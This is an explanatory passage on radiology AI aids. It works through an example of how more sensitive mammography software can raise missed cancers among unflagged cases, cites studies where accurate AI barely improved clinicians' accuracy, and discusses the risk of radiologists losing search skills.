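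Suppose an older program flags 75 of 100 cancers, and readers' detection rate rises by 2 percentage points on those and falls by 4 on the rest. Readers then find 1.5 more of the flagged cancers and miss one more of the unflagged ones. If a newer program flags 80, with a gain of 12 points and a loss of 14.5, they find nearly 10 more and miss about 3 more. The newer program is clearly worth having, though relying on it causes about three times as many missed cancers as relying on the older one.

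Those lost cancers are likely to be the faint ones. The Norwegian tests suggest that newer programs still give the top score to fewer than half of interval cancers, about the same share as the ImageChecker marked. Better software still misses some of the cancers that readers miss.

An accurate aid also does not necessarily make the clinicians who use it much more accurate. In one reading study described in *ESR Essentials*, a program that outperformed most radiologists raised the radiologists' AUC only from 0.87 to 0.89 and their sensitivity from 83% to 86%. In a trial summarised by Sánchez, physicians working on written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Milliken's ECG readers showed the same pattern in 1983. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional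 societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that humans and AI will catch each other's errors.

The weakness of the old aids may also have helped radiologists keep their skills, since a radiologist who rejected almost every CAD mark was constantly practising her own judgement. With the newer program in the example above, she would still reject about 24 of every 25 flags, so she would keep practising how to tell cancer from normal tissue. Her skill at searching mammograms is more at risk, because the program leaves nine in ten unflagged and so gives her little reason to expect a cancer in them.
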